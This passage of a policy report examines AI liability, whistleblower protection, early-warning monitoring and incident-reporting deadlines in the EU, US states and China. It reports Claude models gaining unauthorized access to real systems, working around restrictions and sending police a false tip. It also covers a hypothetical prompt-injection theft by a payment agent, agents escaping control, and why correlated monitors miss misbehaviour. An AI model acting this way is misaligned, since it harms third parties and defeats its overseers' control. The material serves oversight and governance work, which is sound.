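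The court also holds a service provider liable for text that violates someone's reputation or privacy if a victim notifies the provider and it does not promptly stop generating the content. Zhou Jiahai, who heads the court's research office, explained that a provider cannot foresee every prompt or review every answer, but it can act after a warning (程, 2026, *小螺号｜最高法为AI划红线，划出创新的确定性*). People's Court Daily's *技术不是“免责牌”，人工智能提供者需承担更多社会责任* (2026) adds that the court may hold a provider liable without a notice if the violation was obvious. Waiting for a notice is reasonable when a chatbot repeats a false accusation for weeks, but of little use when an agent empties an account in a minute.

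Fault is hard for victims to prove because companies hold the training records and logs. If a company refuses without good reason to hand over electronic evidence, the court may accept the victim's account of what the evidence would have shown. This helps victims considerably, provided the company kept the logs and the victim knows to ask for them.

The EU's new Product Liability Directive treats software, including AI, as a product, and covers products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. A victim must prove that the product was defective and caused the damage, but not that anyone was careless. A court can order the company to disclose evidence, and can presume a defect if the technology makes proof excessively difficult.

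Under the directive, individuals can claim compensation without proving fault for death, injury, damage to private property and the loss of private data, but not for purely financial loss. A family can therefore claim if an agent deletes its photographs, but must rely on its contract, national law or banking rules if the agent loses the family's savings. The directive also excludes free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity. Courts will have to decide whether this exclusion protects a company that gives away a model to attract customers to its paid services.

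A government that wants early warning has a reason to prefer strict liability. Under the fault rule, a company may fear that an internal report of a danger will later be used to prove that it knew. Under strict liability, it pays for a defect whether it knew or not, so it has less reason to avoid looking for defects. However, strict liability could discourage small companies from offering useful products, and the Chinese court chose the fault rule partly to avoid that.

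### Secrecy, and protection for those who speak up

A company will report more candidly if its rivals cannot read the report. SB 53, as reproduced by the legal database Counsel Stack, exempts incident reports, summaries of internal-use risks and employees' reports from the state's public records law. Only officials with a specific need to know may see the internal-use summaries. The Attorney General or the Office of Emergency Services may pass incident reports to the governor, the legislature or federal agencies after strongly considering the risks to trade secrets and security.

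Other developers cannot learn from an incident that is kept secret. From 2027, the office must publish an annual report of anonymized, aggregated information. This may come too late, because a method that an agent used to escape in February could work at another laboratory in March. There are also so few large developers that readers may guess which company was involved. It would be better for the office to send other developers and cloud companies a short technical warning within days, leaving out the company's name and anything that would help an attacker.

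Employees often know about a danger before any authority does. SB 53 prohibits frontier developers from punishing or silencing an employee who reports a violation of the law, or a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, to the state, a federal authority or a suitable person within the company. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel and give the person who made the report monthly updates. But this protection covers only employees whose work involves assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents.

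EU law covers more people but fewer kinds of report. The EU's whistleblower directive protects contractors, former staff and job applicants as well as employees, and in a dispute the employer must prove it had another reason for a dismissal. The AI Office also runs a secure channel for reports. However, the directive only protects people who report breaches of EU law, which leaves out some dangerous acts.

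Suppose a contractor who maintains a developer's servers notices that an unreleased agent has copied itself to another machine. California's special protection covers only employees responsible for safety, so it does not apply to the contractor. In the EU, the agent may still fall under the research exemption, so there may be no breach to report. Neither law clearly protects the person with the earliest warning. A legislature could fix this by protecting anyone who works for a developer, in any role, and reasonably believes they are reporting a serious danger.

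### Rights to be heard, to information and to redress

Regulators make mistakes, and an order against a developer may interrupt services that thousands of other companies depend on. In the EU, a developer of a general-purpose model normally has at least ten working days to respond before the Commission orders it to act, except in urgent cases. The Commission can fine a developer up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, but it must first share its preliminary findings and hear the developer. The EU's Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase the fine. A developer whose model the Commission has designated as a systemic risk can ask for a reassessment after six months if it has new reasons.

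In California, the Attorney General has to bring a civil action, so a developer can make its case to a judge before it pays a penalty. China's general administrative law lets a company state its case before receiving a penalty, request a hearing if the fine is large, and seek review afterwards.

Ten working days is too long when an agent is spreading between servers, so the exception for urgent cases is essential. To prevent abuse, a legislature could make every urgent order expire after, say, 14 days unless the authority has heard the developer and confirmed the order.

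A deployer needs information more than hearings. The developer of a high-risk system must supply instructions that cover its accuracy, foreseeable risks and the oversight it requires. Companies that build on a general-purpose model have a right to its documentation under Article 53, and they can complain to the AI Office if it is inadequate. But a bank that buys a finished agent outside the high-risk categories has no right to either the instructions or the documentation. It has to negotiate for the information in its contract, which is usually possible for a large bank but not for a village credit union.

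People harmed by AI need a way to stop the harm as well as compensation. For many victims, stopping it quickly matters more than receiving money later. In the EU, anyone may complain to the authorities about a suspected violation of the AI Act. If a bank refuses someone a loan on the basis of a high-risk AI system, that person can ask for an explanation of the system's role. In China, a victim of a sexual deepfake can ask a court to order the user and the AI service to stop before it decides the case, if waiting would cause damage that is hard to repair.

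### A payment agent in a bank

In a hypothetical case, a developer with large revenues releases an open-weight model that took 2 × 10^26 operations to train. A firm with twelve employees fine-tunes it to make payments and sells the resulting agent to a bank in the EU. The fine-tuning accidentally makes the model less likely to flag suspicious instructions. A criminal then sends the bank messages with hidden commands, and the agent transfers €3 million from 400 customers' accounts.

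The original developer has the duties for models with systemic risk. Under the Commission's guidelines, the firm takes them on only if its fine-tuning uses more than a third of the original compute. If the model has 100 billion active parameters and the firm trains it on 50 million tokens, the fine-tuning takes

6 × (1 × 10^11) × (5 × 10^7) = 3 × 10^19 operations.

The threshold is about 6.7 × 10^25, more than two million times higher. The rule spares thousands of small firms from tests they could not afford, but even a little fine-tuning can remove a model's safeguards.

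A payment agent is also not on the EU's list of high-risk uses. The table combines the AI Act with other EU rules that apply to banks and software, and marks in bold the duties that nobody clearly holds.

| When | Duty | Who owes it |
|---|---|---|
| Before | Test the original model and reduce its systemic risks | Developer |
| Before | Explain the model's capabilities and limits to the firm | Developer |
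| Before | Test the model again for dangerous behaviour after fine-tuning | **Nobody** |
| Before | Make sure customers know when they are dealing with a machine | Firm |
| Before | Manage the technology's risks and secure the supplier's help in the contract | Bank |
| Before | Keep track of who runs the adapted model | **Nobody** |
| After | Refund the customers | Bank |
| After | Report a major technology failure to the financial supervisor | Bank |
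| After | Report a serious incident to the AI Office | Developer, if it finds out |
| After | Tell the developer what happened | **Nobody** |
| After | Warn other banks that use the agent | Firm, if cybersecurity law covers the flaw; otherwise **nobody** |
| After | Recall every copy of the model | **Nobody**, because nobody can |

The customers are fairly well protected. EU payment law normally requires a bank to refund an unauthorized payment by the end of the next business day. The bank can then claim the €3 million from the firm under their contract, but if the firm has only €1 million, the bank loses at least €2 million. This is less unfair than it looks, because the cheapest safeguard was available to the bank. If it had required an employee to approve any transfer that took a customer's total above €1,000, the agent could have stolen at most €400,000 unnoticed.

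If the agent also scored loan applicants, it would be high-risk from 2 December 2027. The firm would then have to assess the whole system and correct its faults, and the bank would have to monitor it and tell the firm about dangers. This would fill some of the gaps, but the firm would still have no clear duty to tell the original developer. Unaware of the theft, the developer might continue to recommend the model for payments.

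In California, SB 53 would cover the developer but impose no duties on the firm or the bank, and a theft of €3 million is far below the law's $1 billion threshold for property damage. In China, the customers could seek compensation from the bank, and judges would expect more care from it because finance is a high-risk use. The firm's liability would depend on whether it should have tested for hidden commands.

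The Chinese developer of such a model might escape liability altogether. Under the court's guidance, judges may excuse someone who provides "部分代码模块" (some code modules) free and open-source and publicly explains their functions and safety risks. Shen Weixing, a law professor at Tsinghua University, defends the exemption in 央视新闻's *新闻1+1丨人工智能纠纷案件，有了裁判“标尺”！* (2026), arguing that the developer earns nothing from the release and cannot control what others do later. The second reason is only partly right, because before releasing the weights the developer could have tested how easily fine-tuning removes the model's safeguards.

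It is also unclear whether a complete set of weights counts as "some code modules". Many developers may not yet have met the disclosure condition. You Yunting, a lawyer who examined the licences of DeepSeek-R1, GLM-5.3, Kimi-K3 and Qwen3.8-27B for Huxiu's *最高院出台新规：开源AI软件如何做风险披露才能真正免责？* (2026), found that they disclaimed liability but did not describe the models' functions or risks. He looked only at the licences, and a developer could argue that it had disclosed the risks elsewhere, such as in a technical report.

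Most of the gaps in the table are easy to close. The original developer could publish a standard set of safety tests with its weights, and the law could require any company that sells a fine-tuned version to run them and publish the results. Sellers could keep a list of their business customers, as food companies do for recalls. Each company could also be required to report serious failures to its supplier and its customers, so that a warning from one bank reaches both the developer and the other banks. The recall gap is harder to close, so the developer has to do the equivalent work before release, by modifying the model as a hostile user would and testing the result.

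## Watching for warning signs

A threshold is useful only if somebody notices that a model is approaching it, and no single indicator is enough. Tests mainly measure capability. Near misses and behaviour inside the laboratory reveal a model's tendencies, customer use shows what people let AI do, and data centre activity shows where it runs.

### Tests of dangerous capabilities

Dangerous-capability evaluations can give warning months before release if the developer runs them during training. Zhang and colleagues recommend running them at set intervals to provide a continuing indicator of catastrophic risk. If a model's ability doubled every four months and the developer tested it every six, the ability could grow almost threefold between tests. The EU's code of practice therefore calls for developers to define trigger points, such as a certain amount of training compute, a stage of development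 or wider access for users, for lighter tests in between. Developers must also estimate when their models will pass the highest risk tier, which gives the authority time to prepare.

Governments can run tests too. Zhang and colleagues describe a November 2025 report by a Chinese government-affiliated institute that evaluated fifteen code-generation models and found two to be high-risk. One concern was how often non-professionals could get complete attack code from them. If a model's weights are already public, such a result comes too late to stop it from spreading, but it can still help defenders prepare. *Governing frontier general-purpose AI in the public sector* (Xavier, 2026) proposes that public bodies continuously track capabilities, including how long systems can work unaided and which tools they can use.

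Testing does not reveal problems that arise only in situations nobody thought to test. In July and September 2026, Anthropic disclosed four incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorized access to real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. Its pre-release audits had not detected misalignment this severe. The company had never tried a cybersecurity exercise that looked partly simulated and partly real and that could not be solved within the permitted scope.

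Tests can also cause the harm they are meant to predict. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) reported in August 2026 that agents in one of its cybersecurity tests had acted against real people. AISI paused its riskiest tests, tightened controls on internet access and added real-time monitoring before resuming most of its work, according to its *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026).

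### Behaviour inside the laboratory

Developers often use a new model for their own work before the public can. In April 2026 Anthropic reported heavy internal use of Claude Mythos Preview for coding, generating data and other agent tasks, when only certain customers had access. The company did not believe the model had dangerous goals of its own, but had already found it willing to take misaligned actions to complete its work.

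Internal use can reveal warning signs weeks or months before general release, and it involves real work instead of artificial tests. But the developer's staff are skilled and mostly well-meaning, so their use shows little about what a criminal could do with the model. Outsiders also depend on what the developer tells them. If the developer sends California a summary every three months, the state might not learn of a new pattern of behaviour that begins just after one summary until the next, unless it amounts to a reportable incident.

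### Customers and data centres

Monitoring customer use usually gives developers warnings only after release, but it covers far more people and purposes than testing before release. A developer can look for an account that sends many questions about one pathogen, or an agent that repeatedly requests passwords it does not need. Zhang and colleagues note that China's TC260 recommends automated real-time monitoring of the inputs and outputs of generative AI services.

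Criminals can avoid simple alarms by dividing their work. Someone who spreads 1,000 suspicious questions over 50 accounts asks only 20 from each, which doesn't trigger an alarm set at 100 questions per account. The developer could link the accounts through their payment details, though this would somewhat reduce ordinary customers' privacy. It cannot link the accounts to questions the same person asks a rival's model, or an open-weight model on a private computer.

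A compute provider can notice a large training run before the model exists. If each chip performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, a run of 10^26 operations takes about 32,000 chips for three months, and few customers rent that many. An escaped agent is much harder to spot, because one copy may need only a handful of chips, and its usage may look like a small business's. The provider knows who pays, how busy the chips are and how much data leaves the building, but normally not what the customer's programs are doing. If a developer owns its data centres, no outside provider sees even that much.

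### Near misses and people who speak up

A near miss comes later than a good test result, but it is stronger evidence because the dangerous behaviour has happened. In one AISI test, for example, a model's attempt to cheat set off a security alert without doing damage. Xavier recommends that public bodies review near misses, incidents and model updates together every three or six months. A monthly review would be safer for a frontier developer, whose models may change several times in that period.

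Raw counts of near misses can mislead. If a company records 20 near misses in a million sessions one month and 30 in three million the next, the count rises by half even though the rate halves. The rate may also rise only because staff have become better at reporting. Counts from automatic monitors depend on how the monitors are tuned. AISI tuned its cheating monitor to reduce false alarms, and treats the resulting counts as a minimum.

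Staff can give the earliest warnings, for instance that a manager plans to skip a test, which no automatic monitor would record. But employees may fear for their jobs, and whistleblower law does not protect all of them. Outside researchers have less to fear, but they usually have less access too, so most of their warnings come after release. Cal OES's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)* describes a portal through which California accepts confidential reports of critical safety incidents from developers and the public.

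News reports are a weaker source. Xavier, drawing on OECD research, treats them as a possible early warning but not a full measure of harm, because coverage varies with the subject and over time. For example, newspapers will quickly report a deepfake scandal, but probably not a slow increase in agents that ignore minor restrictions.

### From finder to defender

The person who notices a danger often cannot stop it. An engineer may see an agent copying itself to an outside server, for example, but only the server's owner can shut it down. In June 2024 the Federation of American Scientists, a US policy organization, proposed an early-warning system with three roles. A finder reports the danger to a coordinator, who checks the report and alerts defenders who can act.

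In *Macro-Prudential AI Governance*, Mehta (2026) describes how this could apply to models that developers use internally. The finders would be the developer's own testers, hired outside testers, independent researchers and government evaluators. They would report dangerous capabilities, signs of autonomy or loss of control, security breaches, and alignment failures such as hidden backdoors. Each report would state where the model is in use, how well the developer has secured it and what the evidence is, but would not include model weights or user data.

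The coordinator would sort reports by how much damage the model could do, whether a breach is confirmed and whether other laboratories have similar problems. It would send each report to one of four defender groups, which cover cyberattacks, biological and chemical threats, loss of control, and theft or sabotage of models. Each group would have a plan ready for immediate steps, such as isolating a network or revoking access, and would refer extreme cases to the National Security Council, which advises the US president. The groups would include experts from inside and outside government, plus laboratory staff, who would step aside when a report concerns their employer.

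For the escaping agent, the engineer would send the server's address and the agent's logs to the coordinator. The coordinator would check whether other laboratories had reported the same method, because two laboratories that each saw it once might otherwise treat it as an isolated fault. The loss-of-control group would contact the server's owner and warn companies with similar systems.

The scheme's main weakness is its lack of authority. Mehta suggests that the Bureau of Industry and Security, which enforces US export controls, could receive the reports and that the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a federal testing body, could assess them. Neither agency can currently require companies to report AI incidents or enforce a response. The scheme would start as a voluntary pilot, so a laboratory with something to hide could stay out.

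### A warning system modelled on bank regulation

Mehta combines this reporting system with rules borrowed from Basel III, the international banking standards that followed the financial crisis of 2007–08. Under those standards, a bank with riskier assets must hold more capital to absorb losses. Regulators also watch for risks that build up across many banks. In Mehta's version, a developer with a riskier model must do more testing, undergo more audits and accept tighter controls, to a degree determined by three measures.

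The first is effective compute-at-risk, which estimates how much damage a misaligned model could do:

compute at risk = compute × autonomy × reach

Compute is the model's effective training compute. Autonomy runs from 0, for a model that cannot act on its own, to 1, for the most autonomous system in the industry. Reach also runs from 0 to 1 and compares the systems and users the model could affect with those of the most widely deployed model.

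Cumulative red-team hours measure how thoroughly experts have attacked the model to find its faults:

weighted hours = sum over all testers of (hours × independence × access)

Both weights have a maximum of 1. The access weight is 1.0 for testers who can examine the model's internals, 0.7 for those who can fine-tune it, 0.4 for those who can send it unusually many requests and 0.2 for those with ordinary access. Mehta calls these values placeholders.

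The alignment robustness score runs from 0 to 1 and measures how consistently a model behaves safely under attack and in unfamiliar conditions. It combines results from hostile prompts and long agent tasks, including whether the model refuses harmful requests, follows its rules and uses its tools with restraint. Mehta gives no exact formula for combining these results.

The paper's example is a research agent that about 400 people use inside a large laboratory. Its training took 3 × 10^26 operations. It has many tools and a lasting memory but cannot release code on its own, so its autonomy is 0.70. Its reach is 0.15, because it can write to a software pipeline that feeds the company's products. The best estimate is therefore

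3 × 10^26 × 0.70 × 0.15 = 3.15 × 10^25.

The laboratory has only partly disclosed which tools the agent can use, so autonomy could be as high as 0.85. Reach could be as high as 0.25. Mehta uses the upper values, so that secrecy costs the developer something:

3 × 10^26 × 0.85 × 0.25 ≈ 6.4 × 10^25.

The example's top risk level starts at 5 × 10^25, so the agent is in it. Mehta attributes this to the partial disclosure. But even if the laboratory proved that autonomy was exactly 0.70, the upper estimate would still be 5.25 × 10^25, and the agent would stay in the top level unless the laboratory also narrowed the estimate of reach.

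The red-team hours look generous until the weights apply.

| Tester | Hours | Independence | Access | Weighted hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The laboratory's own team | 1,200 | 0.3 | 1.0 | 360 |
| Hired outside team | 400 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 196 |
| National AI safety institute | 80 | 1.0 | 0.4 | 32 |
| Total | 1,680 | | | 588 |

The top level requires 1,000 weighted hours, so the agent is 412 short. With its present access, the national institute would need another 1,030 hours to make up the difference, but with full access it would need only 412. Under this formula, the laboratory has a good reason to give independent testers more access.

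The agent's robustness score is 0.62, below the required 0.75, because it refuses harmful prompts reliably but behaves less safely on long tasks. A single score can hide such a difference. If the score were a simple average, a model that scored 0.90 on prompts and 0.34 on long tasks would get 0.62, and so would a model that scored 0.62 on both. The first would be much more dangerous as an agent, so a regulator should set a minimum score for prompts and another for long tasks.

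Because the agent is in the top level and fails both other requirements, the laboratory must restrict its network access to an approved list, stop it from writing to the software pipeline until an independent audit, and give it no new users or tools. Independent evaluators must then test it before the laboratory can apply for a lower level.

Requirements would also respond to industry-wide conditions, tightening when compute at risk rises quickly across the largest laboratories and relaxing in calmer periods. Controls could tighten at once if a model crosses a dangerous-capability threshold.

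The proposal is untried, and the thresholds in the example are only illustrations. The planned pilot would use exercises, such as a simulated theft by an insider, to measure how quickly the coordinator sorts reports and how long a breach goes unnoticed.

### Seven ways the system could fail

Mehta lists seven failure modes and remedies for each. The last column of the table considers what could still go wrong.

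| Failure | Mehta's main remedies | Remaining weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Companies capture the regulator | Waiting periods before officials join laboratories, disclosure of private meetings, in-house experts | Laboratories can pay the experts far more |
| Government abuses its power over laboratories | Legal limits on the use of data, an oversight board, court review, an expiry date | A government set on abuse may weaken these limits |
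| Only large companies can afford to comply | Lighter duties for small developers, grants, free tools | A small developer may build a dangerous model before anyone notices |
| Some countries do not take part | Shared minimum standards, mutual recognition, export controls | The US, the EU and at least one other major power would probably have to agree |
| Rules slow research or drive it underground | Coverage limited to frontier projects and key compute providers, reviews of costs and benefits | Hidden projects do not send reports |
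| Laboratories rush to a milestone or hide it | Gradual tightening, audits, penalties for false reports | Auditors must know which models exist |
| Laboratories manipulate the measures | Standard scoring tables, publication of two scores, outside audits | The formulas themselves leave gaps |

Manipulation is probably the most serious problem, and Mehta calls it the most structurally important. Banks have reduced their capital requirements by choosing favourable assumptions. Regulators responded by requiring a bank's own calculation of its risk to be at least 72.5% of the standard one. The same percentage would be too lenient in the example, because a laboratory with a standard score of 6.4 × 10^25 could report 4.6 × 10^25 and leave the top level. AI regulators should therefore use the full standard score as the minimum.

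A laboratory could also benefit from the formula without manipulating anything. The formula measures autonomy relative to the most autonomous system in the industry. If a rival released an agent twice as autonomous as that system, the example's upper value would fall from 0.85 to about 0.43 and its compute at risk would halve, taking it out of the top level. Mehta wants the scale to move with the industry, but a moving scale has the same weakness as DeepSeek's relative levels. A fixed reference system would be safer for assessing loss of control.

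Another gap arises because the score is multiplied by reach, so a model with almost no reach scores near zero. Mehta would set a small minimum reach for highly capable models and recalculate the score whenever reach changes. But in Anthropic's four incidents, a configuration mistake had connected the models to the internet without the testers knowing, so an official form would have listed their reach as close to zero. With an assumed minimum of 0.05, the example agent would score at most 1.3 × 10^25, well below the top level. A regulator could avoid this by giving capable models a high risk level regardless of reach until an independent engineer confirms that they are isolated.

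Mehta also acknowledges that the comparison with banking has limits. Auditors cannot check AI capabilities against a balance sheet, no market price constantly reflects a laboratory's risk, and no central bank can rescue the situation if a misaligned system spreads. The measures could therefore give "false assurance". At first, they would be more useful for deciding which laboratory to inspect than for declaring any model safe.

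### Why most alarms are false

Even a good detector produces mostly false alarms when the thing it looks for is rare. Suppose a developer monitors a million agent sessions, and 100 contain a real precursor, such as an agent searching for a way out of its test environment. A detector catches 90% of the precursors and wrongly flags 1% of the other sessions. The result is

true alarms: 100 × 0.90 = 90

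false alarms: 999,900 × 0.01 = 9,999.

Fewer than 1 in 100 alarms is real. If each takes a person 15 minutes to check, checking them all takes about 2,500 hours. Tired reviewers may start to dismiss alarms without looking properly, and then the detector's 90% figure means little.

Requiring a second, independent check of the same quality to agree before the system raises an alarm removes most false alarms. The second check passes 90% of the 90 true alarms and 1% of the 9,999 false ones, which leaves 81 true alarms and about 100 false ones.

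| Rule for raising an alarm | True alarms | Precursors missed | False alarms | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One check flags the session | 90 | 10 | 9,999 | 0.9% |
| Both checks flag it | 81 | 19 | About 100 | 45% |
| Either check flags it | 99 | 1 | About 19,900 | 0.5% |

Requiring both checks to agree cuts the review time to about 45 hours but misses nine more precursors. That is a reasonable trade for minor misbehaviour. For an agent that may be copying itself to another server, missing a precursor could be far worse than spending thousands of hours on review. When either check flags a session, the developer could take an easy, reversible step, such as pausing it, and call the coordinator only if both checks flag it.

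The calculation depends on the checks making unrelated mistakes, which is hard to arrange because legitimate security work looks like an attack to almost any monitor. If half of the sessions that wrongly alarmed the first check also alarmed the second, about 5,000 false alarms would remain instead of 100. Two monitors built on the same AI model are likely to miss the same things, and two monitors that read the same record both depend on it being complete and accurate. Anthropic found that a model's biased reasoning could also mislead a monitor. The problem may grow, since several of the properties that make AI systems possible to monitor are weakening, according to AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026).

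Developers can make checks more independent by basing them on different kinds of evidence. One check could review the agent's actions while another examines network records that the agent cannot alter. If the agent is supposed to be offline, any contact with an outside server is suspicious, even if its transcript gives an innocent explanation. Different teams should also build the two checks, because a single team that misunderstands a danger will probably make the same mistake in both.

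After finding the fourth incident in its investigation, Anthropic searched roughly 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access and flagged 9.2 million, or about 2%. Most kinds of internet access are harmless, so the flags did not imply wrongdoing. Still, reviewing the flagged transcripts at 15 minutes each would have occupied more than a thousand people for a year. Anthropic used Claude for the second review, and it found the same four incidents and no others of similar or worse severity. That is encouraging, but a reviewer from the same family of models may share the faults it is looking for.

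### Signs that Anthropic found late

Anthropic's first search, which covered about 141,000 transcripts, found three of the four incidents. It missed the fourth, from January 2026, because Anthropic had overlooked a set of transcripts from tests with internet access. The company discovered the omission in August, about seven months after the incident, and only because it was collecting material for an investigation by METR, the outside evaluator. A check before each test, such as trying to load an outside web page, could have revealed the faulty connection in seconds.

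In October, Anthropic disclosed a larger group of cases in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), which describes four types of behaviour. Claude exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form on a real website, worked around restrictions to reach data that required a token or a fee, and used link-shortening services to get round the limits of its web tool. Some of the websites belonged to US federal, state and local agencies. Anthropic considered the real-world impact minimal and the behaviour much less severe than in the four earlier incidents.

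In most of the cases, Claude could not complete a task as given and worked around a restriction instead of stopping. Anthropic calls this "persistence". A shortened link is trivial, but the same behavior could be dangerous in a more capable agent with access to a bank's computers. A developer could therefore track how many such workarounds occur per million sessions and investigate when the rate rises, even if none of them causes harm.

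The best-known case began on 18 July, when Claude Haiku 4.5 was creating and carrying out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. It reached a Philadelphia police page about an unsolved murder and submitted a false tip saying it might have seen someone matching the description nearby, though the page contained no description. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026), Claude's instructions prohibited logging in, entering personal data and submitting anything destructive, but did not rule out submitting forms. A monitor that checked only for those prohibited actions could have let the tip through.

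The police website's spam filter prevented the harm by keeping the tip from investigators, but its operators had no way of knowing that they had stopped an AI agent. According to Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026), the police learned of the tip only when Anthropic contacted them on 7 October, 81 days after Claude sent it. They called the delay, which press reports put at two months, "unacceptable".

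Anthropic then cut off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it can confirm that its monitoring reliably catches such behaviour. This is a sensible precaution, though tests without live access reveal less about how agents behave when they have it. The 81 days include the time Anthropic took to find the tip and the time it took to tell the police. Monitoring tests as they run would shorten the delay in finding a tip, but shortening the delay in reporting it requires a clear duty to report.

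## Deciding what must be reported, to whom and how fast

A reporting rule has five parts: the event that people must report, when the time limit starts, who receives the report, what it must contain, and what the recipient must do next. If the definition of the event is too narrow, the other parts never apply. The false tip that Claude sent to the Philadelphia police almost certainly fell outside every reporting law for frontier AI, because it injured nobody. Anthropic therefore probably had no legal deadline for telling anyone.

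### Deadlines in the EU

The *Safety & Security Chapter* of the European Commission's code of practice gives developers that sign the code fixed deadlines for the serious-incident reports they must file under Article 55 of the AI Act. Article 73 sets deadlines for developers of high-risk systems, but it will have little effect until the high-risk rules start in December 2027.

| What the AI led to | Models with systemic risk (code) | High-risk systems (Article 73) |
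|---|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including theft or escape of model weights | 5 days | No separate category |
| A death | 10 days | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of fundamental rights law | 15 days | 15 days |

The five-day category is the most useful for early warning because a developer that discovers a theft of its weights can report it without waiting to see what the thief does with them. But the chapter gives priority to the Act's definitions, and the Act defines a serious incident by its results, such as death or damage. A company could therefore argue that a theft with no further harm is not yet a serious incident.

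Under the code, reports go to the AI Office and, where applicable, to national authorities. The first report covers the dates, the harm and its victims, the chain of events, the model, the evidence of its involvement, the developer's response, and any action the developer recommends to the authorities. The developer must update the report at least every four weeks until the incident is resolved, then send a final report with a root cause analysis within 60 days. It must also keep its records for at least five years.

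Under Article 73, the developer reports to the market surveillance authority of the country where the incident occurred. It may send an incomplete report first, but until it has informed the authority, it may not alter the system in a way that could obscure the cause. The authority then has seven days to take appropriate measures, which makes this one of the few rules that set a deadline for the recipient of a report as well as the sender.

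### Deadlines in three US states

California, New York and Illinois require frontier developers to report "critical safety incidents". Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, point out that the three laws define the term identically. The text in the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* has four categories:

- someone gains unauthorized access to a frontier model's weights, changes them or steals them, and death or bodily injury results;
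- a catastrophic risk materializes and causes harm;
- loss of control of a frontier model causes death or bodily injury;
- a model deceives its developer to get round controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to elicit this, and in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk.

Three of the four categories require actual harm. If an agent copied itself to a thousand servers and hurt nobody, its developer would have to report it only if it met every condition of the deception category. The same category determined whether OpenAI had to report the July 2026 breach of Hugging Face.

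| | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE) | Illinois (SB 315) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Law takes effect | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027, with some duties from 2028 |
| Normal deadline | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Clock starts | When the developer discovers the incident | When it determines that one occurred, or learns facts that support a reasonable belief | When it learns facts that support a reasonable belief |
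| Recipient | Office of Emergency Services | AI office in the Department of Financial Services | State emergency agency and Attorney General |
| Imminent risk of death or serious physical injury | 24 hours, to a suitable authority such as the police | Same | Same |

The Illinois deadlines come from Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* names the agency as the Illinois Emergency Management Agency and Office of Homeland Security. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), large developers in Illinois must publish safety frameworks from January 2028.

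California and New York require incident reports to include only the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a brief description and whether it involved internal use. A developer could comply without explaining how an agent escaped or saying whether it is still active. Both states require the office to review developers' reports, but neither law sets a deadline. New York can fine only large developers for failing to report, although smaller frontier developers have the same duty.

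*New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) describes the 72-hour deadline as part of another unique state standard, in tension with the Trump administration's preference for federal legislation. California and New York both allow a developer to follow an equivalent federal reporting standard instead, if the state has approved it. New York would still receive a copy of each report, but the California text in Counsel Stack doesn't require one, so California's emergency office could stop learning of incidents at the companies it supervises.

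### When the clock starts

The date a reporting deadline starts running from can matter as much as the number of days it allows. Suppose a frontier model escapes its developer's control, destroys several transformers on a power grid and injures a worker. An automatic alarm goes off on 1 March 2028, but nobody reads it until 4 March, when an engineer finds good evidence that the model was responsible. On 11 March, a company committee formally determines that a critical safety incident occurred.

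The developer's first report is due on 6 March if it has signed the EU code and the grid is in the EU. If Illinois law applies, the deadline is 7 March. New York's law joins its two starting points with "or", so the developer could argue for 14 March, although the state would probably insist on 7 March. In California, the deadline is 19 March if the engineer's finding counts as the discovery and 26 March if the committee's decision does.

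None of these clocks clearly starts on 1 March, so a company gains time by leaving its alarms unread. A legislature could remove this advantage by starting the clock when a reasonably careful developer would have noticed the problem.

### China's categories and levels

In China, the urgency of a report depends on the incident's level. TC260 adopted its emergency response guide for generative AI services on 15 September 2025, according to Digital Policy Alert's *National Cybersecurity Standardisation Technical Committee adopted guide on generated AI service security* (2025). The guide helps companies carry out the 2023 rules for such services and also applies to the government departments that respond to incidents.

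MLex's *China issues emergency-response guidelines for AI-service security incidents* (2025) reports that the guide has ten categories of incident, including content security breaches, data leaks and cyberattacks. LexisNexis China's *TC260 Issues Practical Guide to Cybersecurity Standard* (2025) traces the classification to GB/T 20986-2023, a national standard for cybersecurity incidents in general. But TC260 adapted the guide to AI, and Zhang and colleagues note that it covers AI-generated cyberattacks, tampering with models and hidden backdoors.

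A company assigns one of the four severity levels based on the importance of the affected service and data, the seriousness of the business losses, and the harm to society. For example, a leak of 200 conversations from a tax office's chatbot would probably rank higher than a leak of the same size from a shoe shop's. Companies should report incidents at "Level 3 and above" immediately and the rest through routine procedures. Chinese emergency plans usually number the most serious level first, so "Level 3 and above" probably means every level except the lowest.

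Two of the three factors, losses and social harm, measure damage already done. An agent that leaves its test environment but has not yet caused any damage would score low on both, however capable it was. The guide also concerns services, so it may not cover an unreleased model in a laboratory.

### A stress test with ten incidents

Gomez, Harré and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing AI incident escalation*, tested whether such criteria catch the incidents they are meant to catch. They built their own set of criteria for deciding when an incident needs an international response, tried it on ten incidents, and used the results to look for weaknesses in the EU and California rules. Starting from 27 possible factors, they kept eight criteria and applied them in order:

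1. Did AI help cause the incident, and how certain is this?
2. Does an existing legal exclusion apply, such as one for military use?
3. Did AI help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, did model weights leak, or did the developer lose control? If so, escalate at once, even if nobody has confirmed any harm.
4. Does the incident share a root cause with other recent ones? If so, assess them together.
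5. What kind of harm occurred, and did it reach level 4 (severe) or 5 (catastrophic)?
6. Does containing the incident require international coordination?
7. Does permanent damage in one country affect others?
8. Was this a near miss that revealed a weakness in other systems or countries?
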